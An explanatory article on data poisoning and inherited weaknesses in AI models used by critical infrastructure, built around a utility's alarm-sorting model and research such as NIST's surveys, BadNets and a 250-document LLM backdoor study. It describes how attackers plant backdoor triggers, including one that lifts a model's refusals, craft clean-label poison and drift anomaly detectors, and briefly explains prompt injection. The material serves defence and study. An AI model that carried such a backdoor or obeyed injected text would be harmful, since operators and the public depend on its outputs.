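# Data poisoning and inherited model weaknesses as security risks to critical infrastructure

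## What are data poisoning and inherited vulnerabilities?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting AI model misbehaves. An inherited vulnerability is a weakness that a product or service gets from the AI model it is built on. Both are risks of the AI supply chain, which is the data, models, software, services and updates an AI system depends on. They matter to critical infrastructure (power, water, transport, health care and the other services a society cannot go without for long) wherever an operator relies on a model that somebody else trained on data nobody has read in full.

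An electricity utility's control room might receive more equipment alarms than its engineers can investigate. To sort them, the utility downloads a free language model, trains it a little further on an archive of its past alarms, and uses it to mark each new alarm as urgent or not. An attacker who wants engineers to miss a certain kind of alarm could act at four points. They could plant text on websites that the model's developer collects for training, long before the utility is involved. They could tamper with the published model or upload an altered copy under a plausible name. They could break into the utility's archive and change the records used for training. Or they could craft a live alarm message that the model misclassifies, without changing the model or its training data.

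The utility can guard its archive and, to some extent, its alarm feed. It can't protect the websites, and it can test the downloaded model but not read it.

### Training, base models and fine-tuning

The model in this example is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this an enormous number of times, one example after another. Engineers don't write a rule that an overheating transformer is urgent. If the finished model behaves as though it had that rule, it is because the examples shifted the weights that way, and someone who can tamper with the examples can shift the weights differently.

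Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which others can use directly or adapt for many purposes. Official documents often call it a "foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, which is what the utility does with its archive. It nudges the weights as before, but starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only a little, so anything the base model learned can remain if fine-tuning does not disturb it. The utility's alarm sorter is a downstream system, meaning a product or service built on a base model, with or without fine-tuning.

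Poisoning and inheritance overlap, but neither includes the other. If someone poisons a model's pretraining data and the flaw remains after a utility fine-tunes the model, the utility has inherited a planted flaw. If a disgruntled contractor mislabels the alarm records that the utility trains on, the data is poisoned but nothing is inherited. A base model that nobody attacked still gets some inputs wrong, and systems built from it can inherit those weaknesses.

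Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as sensors, pumps, breakers, and the controllers that drive them. The alarm sorter sits at the edge of the utility's OT. It receives reports from the equipment but cannot open a breaker, so a wrong answer would cause harm by keeping an engineer from inspecting a transformer in time.

### The 2024 classification

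In January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024; NIST AI 100-2e2023), a survey of attacks on AI systems. The survey is meant to give security specialists and AI researchers a common vocabulary. It catalogues what attackers can do, but it does not estimate how likely any attack is or recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so the length of the catalogue is not a measure of the danger.

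They sort attacks along five dimensions:

1. The type of AI system. Predictive systems put a label or a number on an input; generative systems produce text, images or other content.
2. The learning method, and the stage at which the attack takes place, during training or after deployment.
3. The attacker's goal. Breaking the system for everybody is an attack on availability, making it produce wrong outputs is an attack on integrity, and extracting secrets is an attack on privacy. For generative systems there is also abuse, where the attacker turns the system to purposes of their own.
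4. The attacker's capabilities, meaning what they can touch: training data, labels, the model itself, source code, live inputs, or only the ability to send queries.
5. The attacker's knowledge, which runs from everything about the data and design ("white-box") to next to nothing ("black-box").

All five are needed because attacks differ in the access and knowledge they require. Relabelling old alarms requires access to the archive but hardly any knowledge of the model. An attacker can design a misleading alarm message without access to the archive, though knowing more about the model helps. Tighter permissions on the archive would therefore stop the relabelling but not the misleading message.

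This scheme divides poisoning into four kinds. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. The earliest known cases were of this kind. In 2006 researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 others degraded a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Owners can usually detect availability poisoning because accuracy and other standard measures fall sharply.

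Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs, so those measures barely change. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Backdoor poisoning creates hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST also uses the word Trojan for this. In the first such experiment, published in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. According to the survey, backdoor poisoning is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the live input, because someone has to present the trigger.

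Model poisoning alters the model directly. Most published attacks target federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful one. A supplier can also poison a model, as can anyone who replaces the supplier's copy with their own.

These categories overlap. Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning describe effects, while model poisoning describes a route of attack, and an attacker may well use it to install a backdoor. The route often matters more to an operator than the effect because it determines whose security failed.

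The survey by Vassilev and colleagues briefly describes how poisoning could affect infrastructure. Power grids, power plants, water treatment plants and refineries run on industrial control systems, and engineers have proposed machine-learning detectors that raise an alert when the signals from such a system look wrong. These detectors must rarely miss attacks or raise false alarms. Because a plant's normal readings change as equipment ages or conditions alter, owners often retrain the detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who feeds in signals that imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to treat those signals as normal, so the later attack goes undetected. The attacker needs access only to the sensor data, not to the web or any model developer, though getting at a plant's sensor data is itself a serious intrusion.

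### Two warnings about the supply chain

In the introduction to their 2024 survey, Vassilev and colleagues warn that scraping training data from the internet opens up the possibility of poisoning at scale, which attackers could use to create weaknesses that lead to later security breaches. Developers scrape because they need so much data. By one estimate in the survey, a model with 500 billion weights would require 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The publishers of large datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, not the content itself. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can replace the content.

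Many organisations now use pre-trained models, either as they are or after fine-tuning, because models have grown so large. An attacker can insert a Trojan into such a model before the organisation receives it, then use the Trojan to disable the model, force wrong results, or make the model leak data on command.

The survey's section on the supply chain offers a simple remedy for substituted web pages. The publisher of a dataset releases a cryptographic hash for each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and the downloader checks each item against its hash. The survey expresses doubt that this will scale to some of the largest datasets. The check also can't detect a page that was already poisoned when the publisher recorded it, because a matching hash only shows that the page hasn't changed since then. For models, the survey recommends scanning the files for known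 vulnerabilities and using safer file formats. It describes how to design models that withstand supply-chain attacks as "a critical open problem".

When NIST announced the survey, it said that no foolproof method exists for protecting AI from misdirection. Vassilev said of anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems that "they are selling snake oil". Oprea added that most of the attacks are "fairly easy to mount", and that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough to poison a model.

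### What NIST added and revised

NIST published two more documents in July 2024 in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a generative AI profile numbered AI 600-1, lists data poisoning and prompt injection under information security. Its entry on third-party components is more useful for understanding inherited weaknesses. Generative AI systems contain datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries from many suppliers. The training data may be too large for people to vet, and many products reuse the same few foundation models because these are difficult to train. Faults may be hard to trace to any one component. If the utility's sorter started to misjudge alarms, the cause might lie in its own archive, the base model or a library. The profile also describes foundation models as possible "single points of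 failure", though that passage is about biased and overly uniform output, not attacks.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI models. It recommends that organisations store model weights and training pipelines as securely as they store code, and document any parts of a model that their secure-development practices don't cover. The guidance is for producers of models, producers of systems that use models, and acquirers of those systems, and it suggests agreements on which party is responsible for what. A utility that fine-tunes a downloaded model belongs to more than one of these groups. The guidance covers only development, not deployment and operation, which are most of what an infrastructure operator does. NIST drafts from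 2025 and 2026 address operators more directly.

The March 2025 edition of the survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), kept the basic scheme but gave each attack an identifier (backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023) and replaced "abuse" with "misuse". It added sections on benchmarks and on AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. It also rebuilt the supply-chain section around data poisoning and model poisoning, and removed the subsection on malicious code in model files. The new edition states explicitly that the vulnerabilities of one foundation model can affect a wide range of applications and users, because in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. Both editions note that models compressed by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that a model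 can run on a small device, inherit the weaknesses of the original and introduce additional ones.

The 2025 text is more reserved about the practicality of poisoning than Oprea was in 2024. It describes poisoning attacks as "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training. I think the two statements are compatible only if one separates the number of bad samples an attacker needs, which can be small, from the difficulty of getting them into the training set.

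The new edition also lists documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it within a day of its release, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which caused the family to be misclassified. All of these systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, which made it easy to get poisoned data into their training. None of the cases involved an essential service or a base model poisoned before its release.

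### Attacks that resemble poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. NIST calls the use of such inputs evasion. A common example is a stop sign with a few added markings that a car's vision system classifies as a speed limit sign. A backdoor triggered by a sticker could look identical to a bystander, but in that case the attacker planted the weakness in the model rather than searching for one left by normal training. Careful control of the training data can therefore keep backdoors out, but it offers no such protection against adversarial examples. These can also be an inherited vulnerability, because an attacker may be able to prepare one on a public base model and use it against a downstream system, which is known as a transfer attack.

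Prompt injection attacks a language model through the text it processes while in use. The model receives instructions and data in the same stream, so text meant only as data can act as a command. In direct injection, the attacker types the text in; in indirect injection, they place it in a document or web page that the system later retrieves. Suppose the utility's sorter consults equipment manuals, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of them. The sorter may give wrong answers for as long as it retrieves that manual, but its weights are unchanged, and deleting the manual ends the attack. Deleting a poisoned record after training does not help, because the record has already affected the weights. The distinction between prompt injection and poisoning weakens if the utility saves its live traffic and retrains on it, because the model's inputs then become training data.

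Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a poisoned model, though people often confuse the two. Several common model file formats, including Python's "pickle" format, can carry instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. An attacker who hides code there gains a foothold on the utility's machine before the model is even used, and the model itself may be perfectly good. This is conventional malware, so scanners can look for it, and formats such as safetensors, which Vassilev and colleagues recommend, are a safer way to store a model. A poisoned model contains no hostile code. Its weights are ordinary numbers that produce bad behaviour, so they can be stored in a safetensors file and will pass a malware scan. Both editions of the survey blur this distinction by describing supply-chain model poisoning as the addition of "malicious code" to a model by its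 supplier. An operator who hears that a vendor has scanned a model should ask what the scan was designed to detect.

### Why a learned flaw is not a software bug

An ordinary software bug is in a specific place in the code. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an input, for example, an auditor can find the line, the programmer can correct it, the vendor can send the fix to every customer, and a test can confirm that the bad input no longer does harm.

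A learned flaw can lie in a pattern across a great many weights, which also do useful work, even when the program that runs the model is entirely correct. Booth and colleagues observe that AI blurs the boundary between a system's code and its data, and that some models are so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly. Vassilev and colleagues note in the 2025 edition that even when weights are published, organisations may be unable to audit them for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. Testing helps, but it covers only the inputs the tester thought to try, and a well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and most defences are used because they have seemed to work.

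Poisoned models are hard to repair for related reasons. NIST notes that making a model unlearn particular examples can be difficult. The exact method is to retrain the model without them, either from the beginning or from a saved intermediate version. The approximate method is to adjust the finished weights to cancel the examples' influence, which takes less computation but offers weaker guarantees. The NIST survey discusses both as ways to delete a person's private data on request. In that case the owner at least knows which records to remove, whereas a victim of poisoning must first find the poisoned examples.

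Repairing a base model does not repair the models already adapted from it. If the developer discovers a backdoor, retrains, and publishes clean weights, the utility's alarm sorter stays the same, because the utility made it from the old weights. The utility has to fine-tune again from the new base model, test the result against its alarms and bring it back into service, and so does everyone else who adapted the old version. They also have to know that they are affected. Booth and colleagues single out the lineage of models as hard to track, since the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and full records of everything that went into them are difficult to keep. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a guide to security controls from a US non-profit research organisation, also lists unclear provenance among the supply-chain risks of AI. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model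 came from and who changed it. A utility that bought its alarm sorter as a finished product might not know which base model is inside.

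## How does corrupted training data change what a model does?

An attacker who adds or alters training examples changes which outputs count as errors during training. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit the corrupted examples just as it would fit clean ones, and it gives no warning because it is working normally.

### Training as minimising average error

Suppose the utility's archive holds $N$ past alarms. Write $x_i$ for the text of alarm number $i$, and $y_i$ for the label an engineer gave it, urgent or not urgent. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ turns $x_i$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$. A loss function $\ell$ scores that prediction against the label, giving a number near zero for a confident right answer and a large one for a confident wrong answer. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

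$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the expression after it as small as possible. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give essentially this formula in *BadNets* and add that the problem is hard to solve exactly, so training programs find a good approximation.

The formula has no term for who wrote an example or why. It also averages over examples, so how far one example moves the weights depends on how many others move them in the opposite direction.

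### Poisoning as a problem on two levels

An attacker who poisons data doesn't set the weights. They choose some of the data, the victim trains on it, and only then does it become clear whether the choice was a good one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Slightly simplified:

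$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(\mathcal{V},\, \theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\, \theta\big)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the data the attacker controls after making the changes $\delta$. The symbol $\cup$ puts the two together.
- $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker, for instance edits to at most 200 records, or alterations too small for a person to see.
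- $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which the victim minimises over all the data, clean and poisoned.
- $\theta^*(\delta)$ is the set of weights that this training produces.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean examples kept out of training, and $L$ is the trained model's error on them. This is the attacker's score.

A contractor who can edit a utility's alarm archive could consider a set of edits, work out what model the utility would get by training on the edited archive, and measure how badly that model sorts ordinary alarms. They would then look for edits that make the model sort them even worse.

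This version describes an attacker who wants the model to fail in general. For one who wants a particular mistake, Cinà and colleagues keep the inner problem and change the score:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(\mathcal{V},\, \theta^*(\delta)\big) + L\big(\mathcal{V}_t,\, \theta^*(\delta)\big)$$

$\mathcal{V}_t$ contains the inputs the attacker targets, with the labels the attacker wants them to get. In a backdoor attack, those inputs also contain the trigger. The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the model accurate on everything else, so good performance on clean data is part of the attacker's goal.

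Solving either problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because testing each possible set of changes means training the model again. Attackers therefore often use a fixed recipe, such as relabelling records or stamping a pattern on images, or they prepare the poison on a smaller stand-in model. The formula defines the strongest possible attack within the limits $\Delta$, and real attacks are usually weaker.

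### Making the whole model worse

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. At the utility, this would mean marking past urgent alarms as not urgent. The attacker needs write access to the labels but almost no skill.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) reports a small test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Khan and Abusaqer trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images after giving a random share of them random wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost only 0.75 percentage points. The modest damage makes sense because about four-fifths of the sevens, for example, are still labeled seven, and the wrong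 labels are spread across the other nine digits rather than concentrated on one.

Flipping chosen labels does more harm than flipping labels at random. Finding the most harmful choice is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate it. The 2006 attack on worm signatures had already demonstrated the difference between random and deliberate errors. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) studied Polygraph, a program that collected suspicious network traffic, found strings of bytes that the samples shared, and turned them into firewall signatures. Its designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the collected traffic was unrelated to the worm.

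Perdisci and colleagues described a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. Polygraph, a system that generates worm signatures, grouped samples by how distinctive their common strings were, so it tended to pair each copy with its own decoy. The resulting signature described strings that no other copy of the worm contained, so it was useless. One decoy per copy, or 50% noise, was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing good signatures. The attacker didn't need to break into anything to corrupt the training data, because Polygraph gathered it from whatever arrived.

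A dishonest supplier would have trouble delivering a model damaged by indiscriminate poisoning, because the customer would see the damage in ordinary performance tests and return the model. Cinà and colleagues also considered it unclear whether such poisoning could seriously damage large neural networks in practice, where the attacker controls only a small part of the data.

### A detector that drifts

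For a detector with a single adjustable number, we can calculate exactly how far a small share of bad data can shift the model while the rest of the data pulls it back. Suppose the detector monitors one sensor whose clean readings are all 50. It accepts any reading within $r = 6$ of its centre and raises an alarm for the rest. It periodically resets the centre to the mean of the readings it has accepted, so that it can track changes in the plant as equipment ages.

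The centre starts at 50, so the detector accepts readings from 44 to 56. An attacker supplies a share $p$ of the readings and always places them at the upper edge, the highest value that doesn't raise an alarm. With $p = 5\%$, the first reset moves the centre to $0.95 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 56 = 50.3$. The attacker then moves up to the new upper edge, 56.3, but the second reset raises the centre by only 0.015. The steps keep shrinking because the clean readings still average 50.

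The drift stops when a reset leaves the centre unchanged. If $d$ is the distance from 50 at that point, the clean readings contribute nothing to it and the attacker's readings sit at $d + r$, so $d = p(d + r)$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{p\,r}{1-p}$$

| Attacker's share $p$ | Centre after the first reset | Limit of the centre | Highest reading accepted at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 56 |
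| 5% | 50.3 | 50.32 | 56.32 |
| 20% | 51.2 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| 40% | 52.4 | 54 | 60 |
| 50% | 53 | 56 | 62 |

An attacker who needs a reading of 60 to pass without an alarm must therefore supply 40% of the data. With 5%, they could move the centre by only a third of a unit, however long the attack lasted. Above 50%, there is no limit to how far the centre can move. Once it passes 56, the detector starts to reject the clean readings as abnormal, so they no longer hold the centre back and it moves by another 6 at every reset.

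The example simplifies a result from Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), which proves the same limit, $p/(1-p)$ times the radius, on the expected drift of detectors that work with many measurements at once. Their first proof assumes that the detector always accepts clean data, an assumption they call artificial. Real readings vary, so the lowest ones fall outside the range well before the centre has moved by a full radius, and the clean data then pulls the centre back less strongly. They then drop the assumption and add a safeguard in which the operator stops the learning and restores a safe earlier state if the rate of false alarms exceeds a ceiling $\alpha$. With a ceiling of 1% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the limit in the example rises from 0.32 to about 0.38.

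Both limits depend on the attacker controlling only part of the data. An attacker who controls all of it can move the centre of a detector that learns from its last $n$ readings by one radius for every $n$ readings they send. Moving the centre by three radii therefore takes $3n$ readings, compared with about $19n$ for a detector that learns from all its past readings. However, a detector that learns from all its past readings also adapts poorly to real changes in the plant, such as ageing.

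The attacker in this example only needs to send readings and doesn't need access to stored data. The victim might notice alarms from ordinary low readings, or a centre that drifts slowly in one direction. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on centroid detectors under availability poisoning, while Kloft and Laskov call theirs an attack on integrity because its purpose is to get one malicious input accepted. Integrity seems the better label here.

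### Targeted errors and clean labels

An attacker who controls the labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by adding several training examples that resemble the chosen input but carry the wrong label. The attacker has to know roughly what that input will look like but doesn't have to alter it when the model is used, which matters if the input comes from a camera or sensor they can't access.

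Often, though, someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. An outsider may be able to trigger alarm messages that end up in a utility's archive, but the utility's engineers decide which were urgent. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* calls attacks that change the labels "dirty-label" and attacks that keep the original labels "clean-label".

According to the same 2026 paper, a clean-label attack must work without an obvious contradiction between an input and its label. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, require each example the attacker has altered to still have the label a human reader would give it.

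It may seem odd that correctly labelled data could teach a model anything false. One method, feature collision, exploits the way people fine-tune image models. The victim takes a feature extractor $\phi$ from an existing model, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and trains only a small classifier on top of it. The attacker picks a target image $z$ and an ordinary image $x$ from a different class. They then look for a slight alteration $\delta$ that minimises

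$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z)\|^2$$

which is the squared distance between the two images as the extractor represents them. To a person, the altered image still looks like $x$, so the labeller gives it the label of $x$. To the classifier, it lies almost on top of $z$. Training teaches the classifier that this region belongs to the class of $x$, and when $z$ turns up later it gets that label too.

The attack depends on the attacker knowing the extractor and the victim leaving it unchanged. Cinà and colleagues report that these attacks work less well when the attacker knows less, and that retraining the whole model can move the poisoned images away from the target. Later attacks partly overcome this by preparing the poison against several extractors at once. Attacks are easier when the victim starts from a public base model, because anyone can download the extractor.

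The victim of a successful clean-label attack would see one or a few wrong answers among thousands of right ones, and every training record that caused the errors would look correct to a human reviewer.

### Backdoors and BadNets

A backdoor is activated by a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, rather than by a specific input. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which inputs the model will receive, but does need to get the trigger into one of them. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

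In *BadNets*, the 2017 paper that introduced the attack, Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it does well on the customer's private test images. They first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label, then trained a standard network. They tested 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, one for each pair of true and false digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, and sometimes slightly lower. The attacked networks gave the false label to at least 99.91% of images with the trigger.

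The researchers then poisoned a detector for US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They tested three different stickers, and the poisoned detectors classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office after putting a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

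Average accuracy on clean signs was 90% for the unpoisoned detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones, so a customer might well have accepted any of them. But in the poisoned detector with the lowest average, accuracy on genuine speed limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% in the unpoisoned one. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately would have had reason to investigate that drop, but no reason to suspect that a sticker was involved.

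In these experiments, the attacker trained the model and had complete control over the data and training settings. Someone who can only slip examples into another party's data has less power, and how many examples they would need has to be tested separately. The poisoned images were easy to spot on inspection because they had a bright mark and a wrong label. But the customer never saw the data, and the accuracy test did not reveal the backdoor.

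### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

An accuracy test estimates a model's average error on inputs like those in the test set. If no test input contains the trigger, the result does not show how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues concluded that such testing is not enough to detect their attack.

Khan and Abusaqer compared label flipping with backdoors. On the digit images, flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.05 points. Adding a small white square to 20% of the images and relabelling those as zero lowered it by only 0.25 points, but the model then classified 98.8% of test images with the square as zero. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on the random forest, whose accuracy had hardly dropped with flipped labels. Tolerating ordinary labelling mistakes is therefore no evidence that a model resists backdoors. The study used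 small models, large shares of poisoned data and an obvious trigger, so it illustrates the contrast but gives little indication of how hard a real attack would be.

The test can't detect the backdoor because the test data lacks the trigger. The model can also learn the backdoor without getting worse at its normal work, because almost no clean training data contains the trigger, so little of it counteracts the poison. In the drifting detector, by contrast, a 5% share of poison meant that for every poisoned reading there were 19 clean ones pulling the centre back towards 50. The simplest kind of image classifier shows how a backdoor avoids this. It multiplies each pixel by that pixel's own weight. If a corner pixel is zero in every clean image, its weight doesn't affect the error on those images, so training can set the weight to whatever fits the poisoned ones.

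This is an intuition and not a proof. In a deep network the same weights take part in many calculations, and a change that suits the trigger could disturb something else. Researchers have proved versions of the idea only under restrictive conditions:

- Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, show that if the clean data does not vary at all in the direction of the poison, a poisoned linear model behaves identically to a clean one on clean inputs. They also prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their guarantee may call for an example far larger than any clean one, and they leave open whether a filter would catch it.
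- Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve the case of a single artificial neuron that sorts two bell-shaped clouds of data. The loss of clean accuracy there is proportional, for small amounts of poison, to the square of the poisoned share at most, so halving the share cuts it to about a quarter.

Neither result covers a large language model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, for a family of linear classifiers, strengthening the trigger used in training makes attacks more successful up to a point and then less successful.

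### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data to poisoned training data strengthened the attack instead of diluting it. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists to the training data, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these included, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

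Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). From those examples alone, training can't tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to attribute the behaviour to the task, so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule the task out, and the name is what remains. A simple regression model captures this. The share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

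$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% once 100,000 closely matching clean ones join them.

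The effect also appeared in a small digit classifier, but it depended on which clean images were added. The researchers put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch then made the network classify new images of those digits as 7 almost every time, with or without extra clean data. For 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had never poisoned, the patch worked 9.8% of the time at first and 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. Those images had taught the network to rely on the patch and ignore the digit's shape. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

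In the earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data left the poison's effect about as strong as before, weakened it, or confined it more narrowly to the trigger. Their own language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so the effect they found may not carry over to pretraining. Even so, if the utility took the precaution of training a trial model on a contractor's records alone and found nothing wrong, those records could still create a backdoor once the utility mixed them with its own archive.

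## How much poisoned data is needed, and can an attacker get it in?

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of a language model's training data. The usual reference is Zhang, Rando and colleagues' *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), first posted in October 2024. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (weights) with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then gave them clean post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The simplest, which made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

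If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attack would get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. The NIST survey's example, a model with 500 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, would take 11 billion poisoned tokens, or several million web pages.

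### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch at 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and training set size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

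The backdoor was the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random fragments of words. To measure success, the team gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly broken text.

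The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also emerged at about the same stage of training in large and small models, after they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

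$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The next table compares this with the older assumption, using the same document length.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
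| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In a set of experiments that needed less computing power, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the model's weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

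The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. On this evidence, a utility that trained its alarm sorter on ten years of records instead of one would gain little protection against a backdoor planted through a contractor's batch of records.

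### Why a backdoor depends on the count

The result fits the previous section's account of backdoors, in which clean data does little to counteract the poison because it almost never contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

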